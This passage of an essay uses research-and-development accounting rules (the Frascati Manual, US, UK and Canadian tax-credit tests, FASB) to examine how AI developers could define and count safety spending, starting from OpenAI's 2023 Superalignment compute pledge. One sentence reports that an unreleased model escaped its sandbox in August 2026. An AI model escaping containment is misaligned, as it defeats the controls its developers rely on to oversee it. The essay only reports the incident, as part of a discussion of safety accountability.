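# Research and development accounting rules as models for defining AI safety work

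## Safety spending claims and the rules for counting research

Companies that develop AI models sometimes state how much of their money, staff or compute (the processing power used to train, test and run the models) goes to safety, but there is no agreed rule for which work they may count as safety work. Governments have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they publish statistics on research and give tax relief for it, and both require them to decide which work counts as research. Their rules, and the disputes over them, are probably the closest existing model for a definition of AI safety work.

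Research rules are an imperfect model for safety spending claims because they mostly separate research from other work, such as production or marketing. A safety spending claim has to separate safety research from capabilities research. People do safety work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, while capabilities work makes the systems able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A single experiment can be both, because safety work is defined by its aim and capabilities work by its result.

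### OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge

The best-known safety spending claim was made without a rule for what counted as safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent, for systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem.

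Ten months later both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people who knew the team's work, and all six said it never got close to 20%. The team's compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had already written in public that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and the accounts differ mainly on when the trouble began.

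So there is good evidence that the team ran short, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise could mean several things.

The announcement gave no figure for the total compute that OpenAI had secured, and "secured" might cover chips on order as well as chips already running. Journalists also interpreted the total differently. The Decoder interpreted it as the computing power OpenAI had secured at that point. The South China Morning Post's headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of whatever the company had, then and later.

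It was also unclear how the 20% would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured chips that supply 100 units of compute a year, and that its supply then doubled every year. Alignment would get 20 units over four years if it received 5% of the original 100 each year, and 80 units if it received 20% of the original 100 each year. On the headline reading, it would get 20% of 100 + 200 + 400 + 800, which is 300 units, or fifteen times the lowest figure. Even on the 80-unit reading, alignment's share of the company's compute would fall to 2.5% by the fourth year, or 20 units out of 800.

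The wording allows most of the compute to be due in the fourth year, in which case OpenAI could have been on schedule in May 2024 with almost nothing allocated. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, especially as the company then closed the team.

OpenAI also did not define the work that qualified. It promised the compute to a problem rather than a team, and wrote that "we expect many teams to contribute". Kahn's sources were describing what Superalignment received. Compute that other groups at OpenAI used on the same problem might also count, but nobody has published a figure for it. OpenAI did say that the new team's work was in addition to the company's existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and similar risks, but that statement leaves open whether the 20% also excluded those efforts.

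OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its efforts. Such a model could presumably do much other research too. Training it would be capabilities work by almost any definition, but would also be central to the safety plan. If the whole training run counted towards the 20% pledge, OpenAI might have met the pledge with one large model that it wanted to build anyway.

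The announcement said that, to succeed, OpenAI would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved the problem. There was no comparable standard of evidence for the compute, and no regular report or outside check. The public learned about the allocation from people who feared losing their jobs or their shares.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman described an approach with more testing of models under development and a "harmony of safety and capabilities". This may well be a sensible way to make models safer, but it makes safety spending hard to count because it puts more of the safety work inside the projects that produce the next model.

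Later claims raise the same questions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This 20% is a different quantity from the one in 2023. An overhead is normally a percentage of the work it is added to, so 20 units of monitoring on 100 units of other work are a sixth of the total, and a smaller share of the company's compute if some of its work runs unmonitored. The overhead is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for one week in July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated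 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, which is a share of research compute.

### Three families of rules for research

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency that surveys research spending, has collected the main official definitions for statistics, tax and company accounts in *Definitions of Research and Development*. These definitions share much of their vocabulary, but they serve different purposes, and mistakes in applying them have different consequences.

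Governments use research statistics to see how much research their country does, who pays for it and how the country compares with others. The main guide to compiling these statistics is the Frascati Manual, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first agreed in 1963 and last revised in 2015. It sets out five criteria for research, including novelty and uncertainty. National agencies base their questionnaires on the manual. In the United States, the Census Bureau runs the main business survey for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), covering for-profit companies outside farming with ten or more employees. Each company decides which of its work counts as research. If it misclassifies some of that work, the national total is slightly wrong and policy may rest on a poor number, but the company loses almost nothing.

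Governments offer research tax credits so that companies will do more research than they otherwise would. A company first applies the rules itself when it files a claim. The tax authority may then examine the claim, and a court may make the final decision. A company that claims too much may have to repay the credit with interest, and sometimes a penalty. If nobody notices the error, taxpayers fund work that the credit was never meant to support. The US research credit builds on a tax definition of research costs, which covers activities "intended to discover information that would eliminate uncertainty" about how to develop or improve a product.

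Financial reporting rules serve investors. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them, a company's management applies them, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. The rules' definition of research and development matters because companies generally have to deduct these costs from profit immediately, while they can spread the cost of many other investments over several years. A company that misclassifies these costs may report the wrong profit. It may then have to correct its accounts and may face a regulator or angry shareholders.

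Whether a patent lawyer's bill counts as a research cost depends on the purpose of the rule. The US tax regulation counts the cost of obtaining a patent, including attorneys' fees. FASB lists legal work on patent applications among the activities that companies should typically exclude from research and development, and the Census Bureau's survey follows FASB. Neither treatment is a mistake, because each definition only has to work for its own users. The rules mostly agree on excluding routine quality-control testing, though the survey lets companies count such testing when it is an integral part of a research project.

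Anyone defining AI safety work therefore has to decide first what the resulting figure will be used for. If outsiders used it to compare developers, it could be somewhat imprecise as long as every developer used the same method. If it earned a developer a subsidy or lighter regulation, the rules would need to be much stricter, because each doubtful hour of work would be worth money.

Safety spending claims currently combine the weak points of tax credits and statistical surveys. A developer gains from reporting a large number, as a company does when it claims a tax credit. But no authority examines the claim and nobody can demand anything back, so a wrong answer has about as few consequences as it does in a statistical survey. The developer's reputation may suffer somewhat. Kahn wrote that the compute story called into question whether the public should trust OpenAI's other commitments, but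 the story only came out because insiders talked to a reporter.

Adopting one of the research definitions would not do much to separate safety work from other AI research. Superalignment's experiments would very likely have counted as research under all three sets of rules, but so would much of the work OpenAI's other researchers were doing on its next model, since they were also trying to find out things nobody yet knew. The rules divide research into basic research, applied research and experimental development (the use of existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes), based on how close the work is to a practical use. A theory of how neural networks learn is basic research whether a safety team or a product team uses it first.

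Some safety work also falls outside research. Staff who monitor a running system for signs of trouble may prevent much harm without discovering anything new. A developer therefore cannot count safety work only as part of its research budget unless it says that it is counting only safety research.

### Borderline and mixed-purpose projects

Arguments about what counts often confuse borderline projects with mixed-purpose ones. A borderline project may or may not be research. A mixed-purpose project serves two aims, such as safety and product quality, and people can be quite sure that it serves both.

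The US budget rules that NCSES reproduces give a yes-or-no test for a borderline case, a federal agency's demonstration of a new technology. The demonstration counts as experimental development if the system is running at full scale for the first time and the agency can realistically expect to refine the design afterwards. It does not count if the agency is only checking the system's costs and benefits for one particular use.

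When a programme both does research and educates graduate students, the agency can be certain about both aims and still not know where to report the money. The budget rule's convention is to report such mixed-purpose activities under the lowest relevant line of the form. For a building that contains both laboratories and offices, the agency may instead work out the research share from the floor area.

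More information often settles a borderline case. For example, it may be enough for engineers to show that nobody knew whether a design would work. Information helps less with mixed-purpose projects, because two people can agree on everything that happened in a training run, including its cost and effects, and still disagree about whether to count all, half or none of it as safety work. A building's costs can be split by floor area because a laboratory and an office cannot occupy the same room. There is no obvious equivalent for a training run that makes a model both safer and more useful, and much of the argument over safety spending is likely to be about work of this kind. A project can also be both borderline and mixed-purpose, which is one reason to treat the two problems separately.

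### Four invented projects

Suppose that one developer has the following four projects on its books and would like to include all of them in its safety total.

Project A is a round of training in which people rate a chat model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. This makes the model more helpful to customers and less likely to assist with something harmful.

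Project B is an interpretability tool, software for examining what happens inside a model. The safety team built it to look for signs of deception, and engineers elsewhere in the company now also use it to find out why training runs go wrong.

Project C is a classifier, a small model that checks requests to the company's paid chatbot for attempts at misuse and blocks the ones it flags. It runs continuously for as long as the chatbot is on sale.

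Project D is a set of tests for whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer must complete the tests before releasing the model.

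## Counting work by the kind of activity: the Frascati Manual

Government statisticians decide whether work counts as research by looking at what people do, not at the name of their department or budget. They have a strong case, because an outsider can check what a project was trying to find out, how people went about it and whether they might have failed, and the answers stay the same when a company reorganises. Names are easy to change, and companies often choose them for reasons unrelated to statistics.

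The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* gives several examples of misleading names. Small mechanical engineering firms often have no research department and record their research under "design and drawing", so a count of research departments would miss it. Other names make the total too large. A company may still call a plant a pilot plant after switching it to ordinary commercial production, or call the first units off a production line prototypes. Routine tests do not count as R&D, even when research staff carry them out.

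AI developers could relabel their work just as easily. If a developer moved a product group into its safety department, a total of safety work based on departments would rise even though nobody's work had changed. If it closed a safety team, as OpenAI closed Superalignment, and the researchers continued the same experiments elsewhere in the company, the total would fall. A total based on the kind of work done would stay the same in both cases.

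The approach has also lasted a long time. Kuusisto and Flowers (2024), in *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work*, trace it to the first edition of 1963, in which the OECD told statisticians to look for "an element of novelty or innovation" and leave out work that followed an established routine. The manual has since grown from 60 pages to 402, over seven editions, but the core definition has kept its meaning. That longevity is only moderate evidence that the definition is good, because the member governments that negotiate the text want to compare new figures with old ones and so have a reason to keep even a mediocre definition.

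### The five criteria

The OECD defines research and experimental development as "creative and systematic work" that people do to add to what is known and to find new uses for existing knowledge. To count, an activity has to be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

A project is novel if it aims at new findings. A company's findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Chemists meet this criterion if they systematically test whether a reaction that factories already use can produce a new molecule, when this is considered improbable in the scientific literature. Engineers who take apart a competitor's product to learn how it works do not meet it, because someone in the industry already has that knowledge.

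To count as creative, work must rest on ideas that are not obvious. Developing a new method of processing data can qualify, but using an existing method does not, regardless of the amount of data. The OECD adds that creativity in research involves a human contribution, so every project needs at least one researcher.

A project is uncertain if nobody can say precisely at the start what it will produce or how much time and money it will take. Building a prototype to test a technical idea that may well fail meets this criterion, but building a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate does not, even if the two machines look alike.

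Systematic work has a plan, a budget, and records of the process and outcome. A small firm can meet this criterion by assigning one researcher to solve a specific practical problem. An engineer who thinks of a clever repair during an ordinary working day, with no project and no record, would not meet it.

The last criterion requires results that other researchers could use or reproduce. A company may keep its results secret as long as it records them for its own researchers. A failed project can also count. Artistic performance does not count as R&D, partly because the performer has no clear way to pass on any new knowledge it produces.

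An activity has to meet all five criteria, which excludes much skilled and original work. Design is probably the clearest case. Designers may create something new and original, in a formal project with its own staff, and hand over full documentation. But skilled designers usually know that they can deliver what the client wants, so the OECD keeps design separate from research. A very ambitious building may still require some research if existing design tools cannot show how to build it.

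The criteria depend less on simple observation than the statisticians' case suggests. A nurse who takes blood from patients on a new drug does much the same thing as one who takes blood for a routine check, but only the first is contributing to research, because the sample belongs to a special programme of tests on the drug. Statisticians could not tell the difference by watching the nurses, so they have to look at the whole project. Without a plan and records, they would have little to check the other criteria against.

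### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

The OECD distinguishes the three types of R&D mainly by how people expect to use the results. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done primarily to learn about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research is original investigation that seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, but it must be systematic and also produce new knowledge.

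For example, chemists do basic research when they study a class of reactions that produce polymers. They do applied research when they try to optimise one of those reactions to get a polymer with particular properties. Experimental development begins when they scale the process up from the laboratory and investigate ways of manufacturing the polymer.

The OECD uses the term "oriented basic research" for basic research that people expect to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving current or future problems. Much theoretical work on AI safety would probably belong in this category, since the researchers have a problem in mind but no product.

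Godin and Lane suggest in *Research or Development?* that the old argument over basic and applied research has lost most of its relevance, and that the distinction between research and development is more substantive. AI developers do much of their work close to a product, so they would also have to decide where development ends.

### Where development stops

*Glossary:Boundaries of R & D* (2021), from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, gives a rule based on the manual's 2002 edition. Work still counts as R&D if its primary objective is to make further technical improvements to a product or process. It no longer counts once the product is substantially settled and the primary objective is to develop markets, plan production or get a production system working smoothly.

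Most of the OECD's borderline cases apply this rule. For example, a company developing a pump for corrosive liquids builds several prototypes and tests how they stand up to different chemicals. All of this counts as research and development, which ends when the company has made any necessary changes and the tests have gone well. If the company then builds a few more copies for a customer with an urgent need, that work does not count, even if research staff do it.

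The next stage, trial production, counts only if it involves full-scale testing that leads to further design and engineering. Retraining workers and adjusting automatic welding machines for maximum speed do not count. Once the pumps are in use, troubleshooting usually means finding a fault and making a minor change, so the company leaves that out as well. But if a problem requires the engineers to do new research, the company can include that work as "feedback" research.

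A pilot plant counts as R&D as long as the company runs it mainly to gain experience and collect technical data, even if the company sells what the plant makes. By analogy, an AI developer that charged a few customers for access to an experimental model could still be doing research if its main aim was to learn how the model behaved.

Routine testing and general data collection, such as keeping daily temperature records, do not count as R&D. Developing a new method for either can count, and investigating a new way to measure temperature does. Data collection also counts if people do it solely or primarily for a research project.

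Of these cases, clinical trials are the most similar to AI safety testing, because they test whether a product is safe as well as whether it works. Companies run the first three phases before they get permission to manufacture a drug. The OECD treats those phases as research by convention, so that countries can compare their figures. Phase 4 continues the testing after approval and counts as research only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance.

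The OECD counts a phase 3 drug trial as research even if its method is standard, because nobody yet knows how the new drug will perform. Testing can therefore be research even when a company has to do it before selling the product. The same reasoning could apply to an established set of tests for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs on each new model. But the OECD excludes routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations, as well as standard testing and benchmarking in a product-testing laboratory, so it is unclear whether the model tests count as research.

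Changing where development ends can greatly change the amount of spending reported as research. In 2016 the US budget office, following the manual's latest edition, told agencies to stop reporting pre-production development, which is non-experimental work on a system before full production, as research. According to NCSES's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021), the federal research budget for 2017 was $125.3 billion under the new rule and would have been $155.0 billion under the old one. The new rule reduced the reported total by almost a fifth without any change in research policy. The excluded money was for Defense Department upgrades to systems already in use or approved for full production.

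This partly supports the statisticians. Defence contractors told officials in interviews that they did not consider a substantial share of this work to be research, so people close to the work could tell it apart from research. But the official figures had included it for years. The Energy Department, the only civilian agency besides NASA that might have had similar work, had never reported any. Agencies had apparently been interpreting the same definition differently. The OECD concedes that the cut-off is hard to define precisely and requires "engineering judgement".

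### Software and machine learning

Software makes the boundary harder to find, because programmers can keep revising the same code and may be experimenting with a product while customers use it. Software also accounted for nearly 43% of US business research and development in 2021, counting both software products and software inside other products. The OECD addresses the problem in *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, which it released as a draft in February 2025 and published in final form that June.

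In the draft, the OECD warns statisticians not to confuse software development with experimental development, because much commercial programming lacks the required novelty, creativity or uncertainty. The uncertainty must be scientific or technical, so a company cannot count a project just because it does not know whether customers will want the product. Ordinary programming can still count if a research project needs it, such as writing software to record laboratory results. If the software also has other uses, the company should leave out their share of the cost.

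The OECD then goes through a machine-learning project phase by phase. Planning counts as R&D when it addresses technical questions, such as whether a method will work at a larger scale. Work on legal questions does not count, though the OECD notes that a company may need genuine research to anticipate a system's impact on society. Collecting and labelling data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project.

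During model engineering, people choose a model's architecture, train it and measure its performance. Practitioners may call this research, but the OECD regards it in most cases as experimental development "at best". It compares the next phase, evaluation, to a phase 3 clinical trial, while deployment is more like phase 4. Evaluation counts as R&D if the research requires it and it resolves the right kind of uncertainty. The presumption against counting work as R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintenance, but a company that develops a new automated monitoring system can treat that as a separate project and test it against the criteria.

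This guidance is an awkward model for defining safety work, because most of the compute OpenAI uses for safety monitoring would not count as research. Only developing the monitors might count.

The OECD expects most practitioners to apply existing model libraries to their own data, so it seems to have had fairly ordinary companies in mind. Companies that train the most advanced models presumably do more novel work, so more of their model engineering would count as R&D.

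The OECD points out that parts of machine-learning development may become routine as companies automate them, and might then stop counting as research. The creativity criterion also requires a human contribution. If statisticians applied it literally, they would exclude any experiment that a model designed and ran without a human researcher, even if it produced important new knowledge. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI. According to EconoTimes, the company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, twice its figure for safety work. A rule for AI safety work should probably drop the requirement for a human contribution.

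The OECD also acknowledges problems with the quality of companies' survey answers. The people who fill in the surveys have little incentive to study the guidelines, so statisticians cannot fix the problem just by adding notes and examples. Statistical secrecy makes it hard to assess how bad the problem is. The OECD also worries that companies are becoming less willing to separate research from their other technical work.

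Amazon refuses to identify research and development in its financial reports. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it researches, designs, develops and maintains new and existing products simultaneously, so any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with its approach. Yet its published accounts include figures for unclaimed research tax credits, which suggests that it can draw some line when tax rules require one. An AI developer could similarly argue that any line between safety work and its other work would be imprecise.

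### The criteria applied to AI safety

The five criteria are fairly easy to rewrite for safety research. The table gives one possible wording and compares it with a capabilities project, in which researchers test whether a new training method lets a model complete longer programming tasks.

| Criterion | Possible wording for safety research | The programming project |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | The project aims to find out something about making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm that the industry does not already know. | Nobody knows whether the method works. The developer can add that a better programmer makes fewer dangerous mistakes. |
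| Creative | The project tests an idea that is not obvious to other researchers in the field. | The training method is original. |
| Uncertain | For technical reasons, the project may fail or need much more time or compute than planned. | The method may fail, or work only on short tasks. |
| Systematic | The project has a stated aim, a budget for staff and compute, and records of what people did. | The team has all of these. |
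| Transferable or reproducible | Other researchers, at least inside the company, could use the written results, including failures. | The next training team will use the results. |

Only the first row mentions harm, and it does so as an extra condition on the project's aim, not as part of the novelty criterion. Without that condition, the safety wording just defines AI research, and the programming project passes easily. If the condition is kept, the result depends on whether anyone accepts the developer's remark about dangerous mistakes, which the five criteria don't help to decide.

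The OECD's examples of software research include more efficient algorithms based on new techniques and original security techniques. A more efficient training algorithm is capabilities work because it lets a developer build a better model for the same money, while a new security technique might stop someone from stealing the model. Both count as research for the same reasons. Statisticians use a separate classification by social objective to show what the research is for, so the manual is not at fault for treating the two alike.

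Closer observation of the work might not help much either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. The two also have similar economics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as mostly intangible, "like all AI R&D", and says it tends to have large upfront costs and to produce benefits that spill over to others.

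Novelty is also hard to judge in an industry that keeps many of its methods secret. Two developers might each spend heavily to discover the same way of detecting deception in a model. If the first was already using the method, the second developer's work would strictly fail the manual's test for companies, but the second developer would have no way of knowing this. It would make more sense to judge novelty by what the second developer could have known when it began.

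### What the criteria can filter out

The criteria would still exclude a lot of spending that a developer might like to include in a figure for safety research. Routine compliance with regulations, public relations, legal advice and advice to policymakers would not count. A developer could not count the cost of managing and distributing grants to outside safety researchers as research of its own. It could include the original report of its findings, but generally not other publications based on them. Routine debugging and standard security checks would usually be excluded too.

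Suppose a developer claims to spend $100 million on safety: $35 million on experiments, $40 million on running filters and monitors, $15 million on routine compliance, and $10 million on policy and publicity. If the experiments meet all five criteria, only that $35 million counts as safety research. But if the developer also labels $200 million of capabilities research as safety, all of it meets the criteria too, and the total rises to $235 million.

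The developer should report the $40 million for filters and monitors on a separate line, so it doesn't need to present valuable but routine operations as research.

A breakdown by type of research could make the $35 million figure more informative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* raises the concern that companies do too little exploratory safety research, as opposed to incremental refinement of current methods. If developers reported basic research, applied research and experimental development separately, outsiders could see how much of the money went to improving the next product. The shares would be approximate because, as the OECD acknowledges, the same staff often do all three types and some projects belong to more than one. They would probably still be accurate enough to identify a developer that did almost no basic research on safety.

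## Counting work by technical uncertainty and experiment: tax-credit tests

Tax authorities also look at what people do, but they focus on uncertainty, one of the OECD's five criteria. They grant a research credit for work in which people do not know whether or how they can achieve a technical result and run experiments to find out. A company that already knows how to build something gets no credit for building it, however much skill the job takes.

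This fits the purpose of the credit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) explains that other people often benefit from what one company discovers. Estimates typically put society's return on research at two to four times the company's own, so companies would do too little research without help. There is less reason to subsidise work that reveals nothing new. Congress's tax committee staff expect the credit to cost $188.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. In a court dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a company normally has to prove that it qualifies for the credit.

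### The four parts of the US test

Section 41 of the US tax code sets four requirements, and a project has to meet all of them. In *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a US Tax Court judgment, Greaves (2024) goes through them in detail.

The first requirement comes from section 174, which deals with research costs. The company must show that the information available to it did not establish whether it could make the product, how to make it, or what the design should be. The standard is objective, so engineers don't meet it just because they haven't read the relevant file. The company must also show that its staff investigated. A meeting or email to ask for missing specifications can be enough at this stage, but a basic calculation from data the company already has is not.

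Second, the information sought must be technological. An advertising agency gets no credit for testing five slogans, however unsure it is about which will work and however careful the tests are.

Third, the company must intend to use the information to develop a new or improved "business component", such as a product it sells or software it uses itself. The court applies the whole test separately to each component.

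The fourth requirement is a process of experimentation. People must start without knowing the right answer and use the scientific method to evaluate one or more alternatives. Substantially all of the research activities, defined in the regulations as 80% or more, must be part of this process. Its purpose must be to improve function, performance, reliability or quality. Changes for style, taste, cosmetic or seasonal reasons do not count.

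The first and fourth parts involve the same uncertainty, but the fourth is harder to pass. For example, engineers who call a manufacturer to find out how much power a customer's new scanner needs have investigated something they did not know, but they have not experimented.

Skilled and creative work can also fail these tests. Buch (2021), another Tax Court judge, rejected a claim by Leon Max, whose company sells millions of garments a year. Its designers, patternmakers and sample makers took great care in turning sketches into clothes that people would want to buy. But they used knowledge common in their field, and Buch held that none of this work was qualified research.

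### Excluded work

Section 41 also excludes some work that might otherwise qualify for the credit. Each of the main exclusions blocks a claim that companies would be tempted to make, and most have a fairly close equivalent in AI safety.

| Excluded work | What a company could otherwise claim | A similar safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Routine testing and inspection for quality control | The cost of checking every unit it makes | Running the same established test on every minor model update |
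| Work after commercial production begins | Upkeep and minor repairs of a product already on sale | Day-to-day operation of a misuse filter |
| Adapting a product for one customer | The cost of filling ordinary orders | Changing a filter's settings for a business client |
| Copying an existing product | The cost of imitating a competitor | Rebuilding a safeguard from another developer's published instructions |
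| Most software for internal use | Payroll and other office systems | A scheduling system for the safety team |
| Research that someone else funds | Work for which a client has already agreed to pay | Tests that a government pays the developer to run |

The exclusion for internal-use software has exceptions, including software for use in qualified research and some unusually innovative systems. A developer that wrote new software to run its safety experiments would therefore not automatically lose the credit.

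The exclusion for funded research is a particular problem for firms that design things for clients. Research generally counts as funded if the client must pay whether or not the work succeeds, or if the firm keeps no substantial rights in the results. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) concluded from *Smith v. Commissioner*, a June 2026 case about architects, that professional firms must now meet a demanding standard to prove that their clients did not fund the research. Safety spending claims need a similar rule to prevent double counting. If a government institute pays a developer $5 million to test a model, the two should not report a combined $10 million of safety spending.

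Some other exclusions would make little sense for safety. The United States gives no credit for research done abroad, because Congress wanted to encourage research at home, but a safety experiment in London is as useful as the same experiment in San Francisco. Section 41 also excludes the social sciences, so a study of how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, or why they fall for AI-written fraud, would probably fail the tax test even though it might prevent serious harm.

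### The UK and Canadian tests

The UK government's guidelines on research tax relief require a project to seek an advance in science or technology that adds to the field's overall knowledge or capability, not just the company's own. The project must also face an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. For example, building a booking website with standard tools does not qualify, because a competent programmer would already know how to do it.

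Canada's tax law covers systematic investigation by experiment or analysis, according to the legal magazine Canadian Lawyer. It includes basic and applied research, as well as experimental development that aims at a technological advance. To decide whether work qualifies, judges use five questions from *Northwest Hydraulic Consultants*, a 1998 case:

1. Was there a technological risk or uncertainty that routine engineering could not remove?
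2. Did the company form hypotheses aimed specifically at reducing or eliminating that uncertainty?
3. Did its work follow the scientific method, including testing and changing the hypotheses?
4. Did the work lead to a technological advance?
5. Did the company keep a detailed record of its hypotheses, tests and results as it went along?

A failed experiment can satisfy the fourth question, because showing that a plausible idea does not work can be an advance. The Tax Court of Canada still uses these questions, and the Federal Court of Appeal has endorsed them many times. They can be hard to satisfy. According to the Federal Courts Reports, National R&D Inc. lost its case in 2020 because it had not shown, on the balance of probabilities, that its project met the criteria.

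The US test does not separately require an advance in the field, so it accepts some work that the UK test would not, as long as the company lacked the necessary information and experimented to get it. But unlike Canada's test, which explicitly includes basic research, the US test requires a link to something the company sells or uses. Applied to AI safety, this requirement might exclude theoretical work on systems that nobody has built yet.

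All three countries judge uncertainty by a more objective standard than the company's own opinion. The US standard also avoids the problem that secret methods create for the OECD's novelty criterion, because a competitor's secret method is not information available to the company. A second AI developer could therefore still count its work on the same method. The UK guidelines make a similar allowance for trade secrets.

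### Phoenix Design Group

Phoenix Design Group, a US engineering firm, designs heating, ventilation, electrical, plumbing and fire-protection systems for hospitals and laboratories. It claimed about $563,000 in research credits for 2013 to 2016, after a tax consultancy searched its past work and found 238 projects that might qualify. The IRS rejected the claims. The two sides agreed to put three projects before the Tax Court as a sample: a psychiatric unit, a new hospital in Mississippi and a science building at Vanderbilt University. Employees had recorded almost 30,000 hours on them.

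The firm argued that its designs stayed uncertain until construction ended, because its engineers might have to revise them at any time. It also compared its six-stage design process, in which engineers returned to earlier stages when they met a problem, to the scientific method. Greaves rejected the first argument because the possibility of a later change does not make the basic design uncertain, and the second because a general description of a process does not show that anyone experimented.

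The project details did not help the firm much. For the psychiatric unit, engineers used the hospital's existing data to calculate the size of the ventilation equipment, and the architect then decided where to put it, mainly based on appearance. For the Mississippi hospital, the engineers did not know which medical equipment the client would buy, so they waited for the client to choose and then calculated whether their electrical design could support it. This may have been a real uncertainty, but the client's purchase resolved it.

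The same hospital had an unusual operating room with a movable table, so the engineers had to arrange the air vents to keep the air around the table sterile wherever it stood. Greaves pointed out that even if the vent arrangement was uncertain, the firm had not explained how that uncertainty affected the rest of the design, such as the switch that brought electricity into the building. The court then considered smaller parts of each system under the shrink-back rule, but found no qualified research there either.

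The firm's best example was probably a steam pipe at Vanderbilt. The steam was over 400 degrees and the surrounding ground about 50, so the pipe would rupture if the engineers did not allow for its expansion. They drew a layout and tested it with stress-analysis software. Where the software predicted too much stress, they added bends and flexible sections, and they repeated the analysis until it showed no ruptures. This looks a lot like an experiment, but the time sheets contradicted the testimony about who had worked on the pipe. Greaves also found that the firm had not given enough evidence of what its engineers did to solve their problems.

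The firm lost on all three projects and had to pay penalties. The ruling is good evidence that a court will not accept difficult professional work as research just because the people doing it had decisions to make. It does not show that designing a hospital never involves research, since much of the claim failed for lack of evidence.

AI developers could easily make the same arguments. They can always retrain a model after its release, and their release procedures presumably include stages called testing and revision. Neither fact would show that a team was trying to answer an open safety question. Similarly, if nobody knows whether a filter will catch requests for help with biological weapons, that makes work on the filter uncertain but does not make training the whole model safety research.

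### Which costs qualify

Even when a project passes, the company can claim only certain costs. The main ones are wages for people who do the research or directly supervise or support it, supplies they use, and part of what the company pays outside contractors. Some payments for the use of computers also qualify, but buildings and equipment generally do not. The regular credit is 20% of qualifying costs above a base amount, but the Congressional Research Service estimates that the average effective rate is 8.2% once limits apply.

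Meta has taken a broad view of these categories. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Meta classifies the data centres as "pilot models" and claims the chips inside them as research supplies. A pilot model is normally something a company builds to resolve uncertainty about a product. Research credits cut Meta's taxes by $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, though it is unclear how much of this came from data centres. Meta has told investors that its research credits are uncertain, and its reserve for all tax positions the IRS might challenge rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years.

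Seven Democratic senators demanded a breakdown of the credits in October 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*). Meta says the facilities require real experimentation, but it declined to tell the Times what made them experimental. Parts of a new data centre, such as its cooling or the network connecting its chips, may well involve difficult research. But if the reasoning in the Phoenix case applies, Meta would need to explain why those parts made the design of the whole data centre uncertain.

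Wages can be just as contentious. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* describes a separate dispute over more than $4 billion in compensation for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta argues that this was a research cost because Zuckerberg invented new features for Facebook. ITEP, a tax policy institute, strongly opposes Meta's claims. An AI developer could similarly inflate its safety spending by including the pay of an executive who sometimes works on safety.

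A safety spending claim therefore needs a rule for which costs count, as well as one for which projects count. If a safety team uses 2% of a data centre's capacity for a year, the developer might reasonably count 2% of the data centre's cost for that year, but it should not count the purchase price.

### OpenAI's request on computer costs

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the US Treasury to modernise the rule that determines when a company can claim a tax credit for the cost of using someone else's computers. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* traces the rule to the original credit of 1981, which covered payments for the use of many kinds of equipment. Congress limited this to computers in 1986, when they were large and expensive, to help small businesses that could not afford their own. The Treasury added three conditions in 1989: someone else must own and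 operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its "primary user".

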